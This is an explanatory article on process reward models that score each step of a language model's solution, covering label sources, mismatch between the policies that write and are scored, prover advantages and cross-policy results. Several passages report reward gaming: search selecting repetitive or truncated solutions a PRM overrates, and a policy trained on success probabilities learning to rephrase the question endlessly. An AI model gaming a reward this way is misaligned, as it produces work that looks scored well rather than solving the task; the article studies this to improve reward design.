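# Training a process reward model on many policies and prompts so that it works for policies it has not seen

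## What is a process reward model, and where does its training data come from?

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a language model's solution to a problem. Researchers developed PRMs mainly on mathematics problems, where solutions take several steps and one error can make the later steps wrong, and have since extended them to programming, document search and data analysis. Developers use the scores to choose between candidate solutions, to guide a model as it writes a solution, and to train language models. A PRM learns to score steps from example solutions whose steps are labeled. Language models write these examples too, and a PRM that works well on one model's solutions can work badly on another's.

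### Steps, prefixes and policies

Suppose that Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 6 notebooks at 5 dollars each, and pays with a 100-dollar note. How much change does she get? A language model answers in four steps:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30 dollars.
3. Together they cost 12 + 30 = 52 dollars.
4. The change is 100 − 52 = 48 dollars.

The error is in step 3. The total is 42 dollars and the change is 58. Step 4 subtracts correctly, but from a wrong total.

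A *prefix* is the problem together with the steps written so far. The prefix through step 2 has no mistakes, and anyone who continues from it can reach 58 without undoing anything. Step 3 adds a mistake to the prefix.

A language model writes by choosing one small piece of text after another, with some probability for each option. Researchers call a model, viewed as a rule for making these choices, a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Because the choices are partly random, the same policy may get Ana's change right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Its solutions also depend on the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it starts, which holds the problem and usually some instructions. Asking the same model for a short answer or asking it to check every line will lead to different steps and mistakes. For training data, a new instruction can therefore act much like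 a new policy.

### Scoring a whole solution and scoring its steps

The older alternative to a PRM is an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution. Its training labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Ana's solution gets a 0 because 48 is not 58, but the label doesn't identify which step is wrong. A PRM trains on a label for each step, here 1 for step 1, 1 for step 2 and 0 for step 3.

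Step 4 often gets no label, because labelling stops at the first mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), the OpenAI study that made process supervision prominent, did this to keep human labelling cheap and to make the comparison with an ORM cleaner, since the only extra information in the step labels was the position of the first mistake. Many later datasets follow the same rule.

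Write P for the problem, s₁ to s_T for the steps, and r_t for the score that the PRM gives to step t after reading the problem and all steps up to t. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the label y_t is the value it should match. Training usually minimises the step-wise cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σ_t [ y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t) ]

If the PRM scores Ana's first three steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.38. If it had scored the faulty third step at 0.90, that step would have added 2.30 instead of 0.22. Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, and training adjusts the model to make fewer of them. An ORM's loss has the same form but uses one label and one score for the whole solution.

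Step labels can also be fractions. The loss for a label of 0.75 is lowest when the score is 0.75, so a PRM trained on fractions learns to predict their average over similar prefixes. Its score therefore estimates whatever the fractions measure.

Early evidence was mixed on whether step labels are worth the extra effort. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that supervising steps and supervising final answers led to similar results on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems, a stronger model and far more human feedback, and their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of their ORM. On recent science and mathematics exams outside the training data, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8%, and a majority vote among the sampled answers 61.3%.

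### What developers do with the scores

In *best-of-N*, a policy writes N complete solutions to a problem and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A PRM gives each solution several scores, so the developer has to reduce them to one. Say Ana's four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.30. The product is about 0.05, the minimum is 0.20 and the last score is 0.30. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues got the best results from the last score alone, and suspected that their fractional labels were the reason. They also used a variant called weighted best-of-N, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest sum.

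*Beam search* uses the PRM earlier, while the solutions are still being written. In the procedure of Snell and colleagues, with N = 16 candidates and a beam width M of 4, the policy writes 16 versions of the first step, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M = 4. The policy then writes 4 possible next steps for each of these, which makes 16 prefixes again. This repeats until the solutions end or the search reaches 40 rounds. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the sample budget was small, but often fell behind it when the budget was large. Some of the solutions it selected ended in repetitive steps with little content, or were only one or two steps long. The search had found text that the PRM overrated, which is a risk whenever a procedure optimizes hard against an imperfect score.

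The remaining use is *reinforcement learning*. The policy writes solutions, the PRM scores the steps, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring steps more probable. With an outcome reward alone, Ana's solution gets a single zero at the end, and the algorithm has no direct way to credit the two good steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces this use back to Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that used step scores as rewards in PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the PRM has to score the output of a model that keeps changing.

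### Human labels

The first large set of step labels, PRM800K, came from people. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

A single generator, fine-tuned from the GPT-4 base model to put each step on a new line, wrote every solution. The labellers mostly received solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current best PRM rated highly, rather than a random sample. Each of these solutions was certain to contain an error that the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions uniformly at random.

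### Monte Carlo labels

Human labelling was slow and expensive, so Math-Shepherd replaced it with computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in terms of a "completer", a policy that receives a prefix of a solution and writes the rest several times. A program checks the final answers, and the fraction that are correct becomes the label for the last step in the prefix.

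If a completion policy samples eight completions from the prefix that ends with Ana's step 2, and six reach the correct answer of 58 while two make an addition error, the Monte Carlo label is 6/8 = 0.75. This label estimates the success probability, which is the chance that this particular policy reaches the right answer from this prefix. The estimate is rough, since with eight samples and a true chance of 75%, its standard error is about 15 percentage points.

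Developers can keep the fraction as a *soft* label or convert it to a *hard* label, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd used hard labels, while Snell and colleagues used soft labels from 16 completions per step.

Labeling steps this way takes many completions. A 16-step solution with 8 completions per step needs 128. Luo and colleagues reduce this number by using binary search to find the first error. They test the prefix at the midpoint. If any completion succeeds, the error must come after the prefix, and if none does, the error is probably within it. Four rounds, or 32 completions, are enough for the 16 steps. The search assumes that no completion succeeds from a prefix with an error and that at least one succeeds from a correct prefix. They used this method to collect more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

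### A language model as judge

It has become common to have a strong language model read each step and decide whether it is correct, much as the human labellers did, instead of having it finish the solution. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which covers data analysis, one large model (Qwen3-235B) makes a first pass over the steps. Another (DeepSeek-V3.2) assigns the final step rewards after the labels are checked against human experts.

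Judges label some kinds of step more reliably than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) presents a PRM for systems that search for documents before they answer. Its judge's labels on 50 solutions agreed with the team's own labels 84% of the time. A separate audit with a frontier model measured agreement by kappa, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, though reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit.

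In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared all three sources of labels. They trained one PRM on 860,000 solutions labelled with completions, another on the same solutions labelled by a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a third on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step of a solution or report that there is none. F1 on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and on correct solutions.

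| Labels | Training samples | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Average accuracy in best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The first two rows can be compared directly because only the labels differ, and the PRM trained on the judge's labels was better at finding errors. The human row is harder to interpret because its solutions also came from a different model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the human labels from the effect of the solutions. In best-of-8 the order was reversed, with small gaps, and majority vote reached 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the labels from the judge and the completions put the error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on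 it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Several sources that take less work have appeared since. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) checks logical steps with Z3, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how far a step moves a model's own probabilities toward the right answer and away from a wrong one. This reduces labelling time and computation by more than 80% compared with completions. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes labels from how a model routes text among its internal sub-networks.

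### Where a policy enters the data

Training and using a PRM involves up to three policies, which may all be the same model. The *source policy* writes the training solutions. The *completion policy*, used only for Monte Carlo labels, finishes partial solutions, and the labels are computed from these completions. The *target policy* is the one that the finished PRM helps to train, or whose outputs it scores or ranks.

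The source policy determines which prefixes the PRM is trained on. If the policy always works out the pens before the notebooks and never rechecks its sums, the training set will contain no solutions that start with the notebooks and none in which a later step corrects an earlier one. This is true however the steps are labelled, even if a human labels them perfectly.

A Monte Carlo label depends on the completion policy as well as on the step being labelled. From the prefix that ends with Ana's faulty step 3, a policy that never checks its work will reach 58 in none of 8 attempts, so the label is 0. A policy that notices the bad sum in 2 of 8 attempts produces a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, even though the step is equally wrong. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM proper, which should assess whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which predicts how well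 the rest of the solution will go. Monte Carlo labels train something closer to a value model, and Snell and colleagues interpret their PRM's scores that way, as estimates of how well the policy that did the sampling will do from that step.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how much the choice of completion policy affects the labels. They produced hard labels for steps that humans had already marked, and changed only the model that wrote the completions. F1 against the human labels ranged from 0.698 with a small mathematics model to 0.521 with a general-purpose model of 7 billion parameters. A general-purpose model of 32 billion parameters scored 0.549, still well below the small mathematics model, so using a larger model did not guarantee better labels.

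The studies above filled the three roles like this:

| Study | Source policy | Origin of the step labels | Target policy in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | One generator built on GPT-4 | Human labellers | The same generator |
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Completions by PaLM 2 | PaLM 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 860,000 solutions | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Completions by Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
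| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math models | Completions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |

In every row, the source and the target come from the same developer, and in the first two rows they are the same model. Someone who downloads a PRM and applies it to their own model does not have this advantage.

A *policy-agnostic* PRM is meant to score any target policy's steps accurately, including those of policies that contributed nothing to its training. *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls this a universal PRM. It argues that earlier automated methods learn a reward function tied to one sampling policy, and it draws its own training solutions from many models and instruction prompts. With judged labels, the goal is to recognise whether a step is correct, whichever policy wrote it. With Monte Carlo labels, one must also decide which policy's success probability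 the PRM should estimate, because two target policies may have different chances of success from the same prefix.

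## Why can a reward fitted to one policy mislead another?

Tan and colleagues argue in AURORA that a reward function that depends on one sampling policy reflects only some of the prefixes that solutions can pass through and is not suited to improving all policies.

A reward fitted to one policy can mislead another because the target policy may write prefixes unlike any in the training data, and because the labels may reflect another policy's chances of success. Sampling solutions from more policies helps with the missing prefixes but does not by itself fix the labels.

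### Prefixes missing from the training data

Suppose the source policy answers counting problems by listing every case, while the target policy uses formulas. Training corrects the PRM's scores only on the prefixes in the data, so its score for a misapplied formula depends on how the PRM generalizes from other examples.

Reinforcement learning theory has a measure for this mismatch, which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use to bound the error of a learned reward. Let d_source(c) be the probability that a solution by the source policy passes through prefix c, and d_target(c) the same probability for the target policy. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

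C = max over c of d_target(c) / d_source(c)

If the target policy reaches some prefix in 10% of its solutions and the source policy reaches it in 0.1%, C is at least 100. Jia and colleagues fit a step reward to the final outcomes of n training solutions and bound the error in the target policy's average reward. The bound grows with √(C/n), so raising C from 1 to 100 makes it ten times larger, and offsetting that takes 100 times as many training solutions. If the source policy never writes the prefix, C is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

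Training on a mixture of source policies lowers C. When K policies contribute equal shares of the solutions, the mixture reaches any prefix at least 1/K as often as each contributor does, so C is at most K for each of them. This bound doesn't hold for a policy outside the mixture. Two policies also rarely write the same long prefix word for word, so the exact ratio can be large even when their solutions are similar. In practice, a PRM has to treat a misapplied formula in new wording like the ones in its training data, and only experiments can show how well this works.

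Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show the effect of coverage in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, though with reward models that score whole responses to general instructions. They trained five reward models for one 2.8-billion-parameter policy. For some share of the prompts, the training responses came from that policy, and for the rest they came from the existing UltraFeedback dataset. A stronger reward model, standing in for human preferences, labelled all the responses. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs that a reward model ranked correctly.

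| Share of prompts with the target policy's own responses | Accuracy on the target policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model with the best accuracy on the dataset was the worst on the target policy. The labels came from the same source throughout, so the difference comes from the responses. The middle row is encouraging for mixed data. Compared with training only on the target policy's responses, an even split lost 2 points on those responses and gained almost 13 on the others. However, the mix included responses from the target policy.

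### Labels that describe another policy's chances

The chance of success from a prefix depends on which model continues it and how that model samples. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that the PRM receives neither as input. Its single score for a prefix cannot be right for two policies whose chances of success differ.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error in two. Write r(c) for the PRM's score of prefix c, q₁(c) for the success probability of the completion policy that produced the labels, and q₂(c) for that of the target policy. Subtracting q₁(c) and adding it back gives:

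r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)]

The left bracket is the fitting error, which comes from too little data or imperfect training and grows when prefixes are missing from the training data. The right bracket is the policy gap, a real difference between two policies that remains even if the PRM has learned its labels perfectly. Qiao and colleagues call these "PRM uncertainty" and "policy uncertainty", and propose a method that corrects for both.

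Take a prefix from which a strong completion policy succeeds 87.5% of the time and a weaker target policy 25% of the time. The PRM scores it at 0.80:

0.80 − 0.25 = (0.80 − 0.875) + (0.875 − 0.25) = −0.075 + 0.625 = 0.55

The PRM's score is slightly below the strong policy's chance of success and 55 percentage points above the weak policy's. More labels from the strong policy would make the score less accurate for the weak one. As the score approaches 0.875, the fitting error falls to zero, but the total error rises to 0.625.

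An inflated score does damage when a developer reads it as a probability. Suppose the developer wants a 95% chance that at least one completion from this prefix is right. With success probability p, this takes log(0.05)/log(1 − p) completions, rounded up. That is 2 completions at the PRM's score of 0.80, but 11 at the true value of 0.25. A developer who trusts the PRM and stops at 2 has a 44% chance instead of 95%. Park and colleagues found that even leading PRMs tend to score too high, especially with weaker models and with problems harder than those in the training data.

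The policy gap disappears once a solution reaches its final answer, because the success probability is then 1 or 0 for every policy. Best-of-N therefore avoids the gap when it ranks solutions by their last score alone. But beam search and reinforcement learning use the scores of earlier steps, where two policies can differ most.

### When two policies need opposite rankings

Overrating a policy's candidates does not by itself lead to a wrong choice between them, because best-of-N and beam search depend only on the order of the scores. Park and colleagues note that any monotonic transformation of the true success probabilities keeps that order. If a weak policy's chances of success were always half those of a strong one, the strong policy's values would rank candidates equally well for both.

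The better next step can depend on the policy. Suppose a solution could correctly continue with step A, which sets up a short but difficult algebraic argument, or step B, which begins a long list of easy cases. A strong policy can handle the algebra, but a weak one usually can't.

| Origin of the scores | Step A | Step B | Preferred step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong policy's success probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
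| Weak policy's success probability | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| Equal pool of completions from both | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |
| Judge's labels | 1 | 1 | Neither |

A PRM that has learned the strong policy's values perfectly scores step A higher, but the weak policy succeeds only 10% of the time from step A, compared with 50% from the other step. Pooling both policies' completions reverses the ranking, which helps the weak policy but lowers the strong policy's success rate by 10 percentage points.

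The pooled ranking also depends on the mix of policies. If w is the strong policy's share of the completions, the pooled values are 0.1 + 0.8w for A and 0.5 + 0.3w for B, so A ranks higher only when w exceeds 0.8. No value of w ranks A and B correctly for both policies. A PRM might partly avoid this problem if the text of a prefix, such as its formatting, shows which policy wrote it, but with a new policy that clue could be absent or misleading.

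Judged labels do not depend on which policy continues from the step, so there is no policy gap to correct. However, the two steps tie in the last row because both are correct, and the labels don't measure which one a given policy can finish. A search that breaks the tie at random gives the weak policy a 30% chance of success, better than A and worse than B.

Sampling from diverse policies can supply prefixes missing from the training data with any kind of label, provided that the new policy's steps resemble some in the mixture. With Monte Carlo labels, the PRM learns the completion policies' average chance of success. Adding more completion policies changes this average, but it still differs from a particular target policy's chance. Judged labels, which AURORA uses, avoid this gap, although the judge can still be wrong and the PRM still cannot adapt its scores to a policy's abilities.

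### The case for measuring progress with a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for deliberately choosing a completion policy that differs from the target policy, a mismatch that has so far looked like a defect. They think a step's reward should serve to produce more right final answers, and they reject the usual view that it should measure whether the step is correct. A policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it finds a right answer.

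They propose to reward progress, meaning the change in success probability that a step brings about, and to measure it with a policy other than the one they want to improve. They call the policy under improvement the *base policy*, π, which is the target policy in the terms used so far. The policy that measures progress is the *prover*, μ, and it plays the part of the completion policy. Write V^μ(s) for the prover's success probability from prefix s, and Q^μ(s, a) for its success probability after step a. The *advantage* of the step is the difference:

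A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

A step's advantage measures how much it changes the prover's chance of success. A step that raises that chance from 0.60 to 0.70 has an advantage of 0.10, while a step that restates the problem leaves it at 0.60 and has an advantage of zero. Ranking by success probability alone ignores this change, so beam search can keep a step that lowers the chance by 0.05 after a promising prefix and drop one that raises it by 0.20 after a weaker prefix.

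#### Why another policy's advantages can be safe to use

A solution's advantages always add up to the final outcome minus the prover's starting chance of success, which limits the harm a foreign prover can do. Suppose that chance starts at 0.60 and moves to 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00 as a solution reaches the right answer. The advantages are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.40. If the chance instead moves to 0.70, 0.30 and 0, the advantages add up to −0.60. The intermediate values cancel, so a right solution's total is exactly 1 higher than a wrong one's on the same problem, whichever policy is the prover.

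Jia and colleagues prove in general that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy the same as under the original reward. They also prove that using success probabilities instead can change the best policy. In one case they construct, the policy that maximises the sum of another policy's success probabilities falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 1/3, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. In the example above, the successful solution's success probabilities add up to 2.60, but a policy could collect 3.00 by restating the problem five times.

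When Setlur and colleagues trained a policy with a strong prover's success probabilities as part of the reward, the policy learned to begin its answers by rephrasing the question and never stopped doing so.

The theorem describes the best policy under the summed rewards, but beam search keeps or drops a prefix based on its current score, before the full sum is available. The guarantee also weakens as the learned advantages become less accurate and as coverage gets worse, so a good choice of reward does not remove the problem of missing prefixes.

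#### Which provers help?

Setlur and colleagues do not use the prover's advantage on its own. They add it to the base policy's success probability, with a weight α, and call the result the *effective reward*:

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a model trained to predict A^μ. The base policy makes a poor prover for itself. In reinforcement learning, its own advantages lead to the same update as the outcome reward alone, because standard algorithms already compute them. If the base policy nearly always fails, its advantages are also close to zero everywhere. A prover that succeeds from almost any prefix also has advantages close to zero, because its chance of success barely changes from one step to the next.

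A useful prover, which Setlur and colleagues call *complementary*, must meet two conditions. Its advantages must vary enough to distinguish between the steps the base policy writes, and they must not conflict too strongly with the base policy's own advantages. Setlur and colleagues support these conditions with a theorem about improvement per update, but the published proof has inconsistent signs, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

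Steps A and B show why it matters that the prover and the policy agree on which step is better. With the strong policy as prover for the weak one, the effective reward of A minus that of B is (0.1 − 0.5) + α(0.9 − 0.8), or −0.4 + 0.1α. The weak policy is more likely to succeed from B, so B has the higher effective reward until α exceeds 4. With the roles exchanged, the difference is 0.1 − 0.4α, so the strong policy's worse step, B, has the higher effective reward once α exceeds 0.25. Setlur and colleagues used weights of 0.2 to 0.5 for search and 3 to 5 for reinforcement learning, large enough for a badly matched prover to do harm.

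One convenient family of provers comes from the base policy itself. A best-of-K prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, assuming a perfect way to pick the right one, so that:

Q^μ(s, a) = 1 − (1 − Q^π(s, a))^K

If the base policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 10% after another, a best-of-4 prover succeeds about 19% and 34% of the time, which roughly triples the difference between the steps. If K is too large, however, a best-of-K prover shows almost no difference between them. For example, when the base policy succeeds 30% of the time after one step and 60% after another, a best-of-32 prover succeeds almost every time after either.

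#### What the experiments found

Setlur and colleagues began with a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols, and found that only provers of moderate strength helped. With the effective reward, the network reached 100% accuracy within 350 training iterations and was about ten times as sample-efficient as with the outcome reward.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Beam search with PAVs was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, but that comparison changes both the search method and the reward. Beam search with PAVs also did better than beam search with the base policy's success probabilities alone, which is a better test of the prover's contribution because the search method stays the same.

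For the smallest model, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 9B model was the best prover for the 2B model, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B model. For the 27B model, the weaker 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Policies trained with the effective reward were over 7% more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards, and the 2-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base policies. Both base policies soon became stronger than their provers, but the fixed PAVs kept helping. Papers such as *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* still use the approach as a point of comparison.

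These results show that step labels don't have to come from the target policy, but they are weaker evidence that any PRM works with any policy. All the models belonged to one family and had the same fine-tuning data, which keeps their prefixes fairly similar. Half of the effective reward is also the base policy's own success probability. Setlur and colleagues compared provers for each base policy and tuned α on a validation set, and the best prover changed with the base policy. They leave open how to choose a prover automatically as the base policy changes during training.

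### Accurate scores that give a weak training signal

The requirement that a prover tell the base policy's steps apart has a counterpart for reward models in general. Razin and colleagues study *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the outputs of a particular policy. For a prompt x and two independent outputs y and y′ from the policy, it equals:

½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

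Suppose a policy writes two outputs equally often. One reward model scores them 0.10 and 0.90, and another scores them 0.49 and 0.51. Both models rank the outputs the same way and are equally accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more probable when they score above the policy's average. If the outputs that a policy usually writes all score about the same, the scores provide only a weak training signal.

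Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold, with the other terms held fixed. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to arbitrarily slow learning.

The variance of the reward depends on what a policy tends to write, so one reward model can work well for some policies and poorly for others. In the proof, two reward models each give a high score to a different excellent output and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first output learns quickly from the first reward model, but it learns extremely slowly from the second because it almost never writes the output that model scores highly. The result is reversed for a policy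 that sometimes writes the second output and almost never writes the first.

The experiments support this. Besides the five reward models in the earlier table, the team built one that kept the true order of all responses but squeezed the scores together. After scaling to make the models comparable, its variance was 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. The policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with the less accurate ones. A further test used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families, and the reward model that led to the largest true improvement differed from policy to policy.

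A reward model with high variance can still mislead a policy if it is inaccurate. One of the public reward models had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with those scores. Razin and colleagues also found that training long enough on an imperfect reward can lower the true reward.

They studied single scores for whole responses, but the same difficulty can arise with step scores. If a policy rarely makes a mistake in its opening steps, a PRM with judged labels will score nearly all of them close to 1, as it would steps A and B, and reinforcement learning will get little from those scores. Best-of-N does not have this problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate, even if its score is only slightly higher. A PRM that ranked every policy's solutions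 correctly would therefore be enough to choose among finished solutions, but policies trained on its scores could still learn at very different speeds.

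## What happens when a process reward model scores a policy it was not trained on?

Some PRMs choose worse answers for a new policy than a majority vote would, while others raise its accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A mismatch between source and target policy may explain some of the failures, but the PRMs that failed also differed from the successful ones in their labels and the models they started from.

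### An early failure with PRM800K

In 2024, Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, which contains solutions by GPT-4, and used it to choose among solutions by PaLM 2 models. Even best-of-N easily exploited this PRM, finding solutions that scored well but were wrong. The researchers suspected a distribution shift between the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 solutions. Hiring people to label PaLM 2 solutions would have been expensive, so they sampled solutions from their own model and labelled the steps with its completions. The PRM trained on these labels consistently did better than an ORM.

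The distribution shift was a hypothesis that Snell and colleagues did not test separately. When they changed the source policy, they also replaced human judgements of correctness with estimates of PaLM 2's chance of success. A controlled test would have changed only the policy that wrote the solutions.

Search can also exploit a PRM that was trained on the policy it scores. Snell and colleagues trained the new PRM on their own model's solutions, then searched with it on test problems sorted into five groups by difficulty. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. They reasoned that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so a stronger search mostly amplifies whatever spurious features the PRM has learned.

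Another property of PRM800K could make a PRM trained on it exploitable with any target policy. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A PRM that labeled every step correct would be right on almost three quarters of the steps but useless for choosing between solutions. The paper argues that cross-entropy training makes this imbalance worse, and finds that existing PRMs label too many steps correct.

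### Seven PRMs and two families of policies

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, made a much broader comparison. Training a new PRM for every policy takes too much computation, so they tested how well seven public PRMs work with policies that mostly did not generate the PRMs' training data.

| PRM | Model it started from | Source policies |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics |
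| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | deepseek-math-7b-instruct |
| Skywork-PRM (1.5B and 7B) | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Llama-2, fine-tuned on mathematics, and Qwen2-Math |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7B and 72B) | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math |

The target policies were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The test problems were MATH-500, which has 500 problems from MATH, and AIME24, which has the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and is harder. Each PRM guided best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search, which splits the budget into separate beam searches so that one group of similar prefixes cannot crowd out the rest. Budgets ranged from 4 to 256 candidates.

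On MATH-500, beam search and tree search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse results than majority voting. With the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, its accuracy rose substantially as the compute budget grew. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 7B Skywork PRM and both Qwen2.5-Math PRMs again worked well, but the others did not.

Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise poorly across policies and tasks, but their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that some of the PRMs were better than others for both policies. If the match between a PRM's source and the policy decided the outcome, the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs should have worked for the Qwen policy and failed for the Llama one, but they worked for both. The smallest Skywork PRM started from a Qwen model and was trained partly on Qwen solutions, yet it helped the Llama policy and not the stronger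 Qwen policy. Liu and colleagues also found that the accuracy of PRM-guided search on MATH (Y) rose with a PRM's general ability to supervise steps (X), and they fitted the curve Y = 7.66 log(X) + 44.31.

The accuracy of the best setting for each policy on MATH-500 gives an idea of what a good PRM can add:

| Target policy | Single answer | Majority vote | Best PRM-guided setting |
|---|---|---|---|
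| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

Choosing the best setting for each policy overstates how well the PRMs perform. Still, the 8B Llama policy scored 14 points higher with a PRM than with majority voting, even though none of the PRMs were trained on solutions from a Llama 3 model. A 7B PRM also worked well with the 72B policy.

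On AIME24, which was harder, both policies became much more likely to produce at least one right answer among their candidates as the budget grew. But PRM-guided accuracy improved only moderately, because the PRMs often failed to select a right answer when there was one.

### How a PRM ends up below a majority vote

A majority vote needs no reward model, so using a PRM that does worse than the vote is worse than using none. Suppose a policy answers Ana's question 16 times and gets 58 dollars in nine solutions and various wrong answers in the other seven. The vote picks 58. Best-of-16 also picks 58 unless one of the seven wrong solutions outscores all the correct ones. If each wrong solution has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the risk is 13%. With 256 solutions in the same proportions, 112 are wrong and the risk is 90%. A larger sample makes the vote more reliable, but it also gives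 a PRM that overrates some wrong solutions more chances to pick one.

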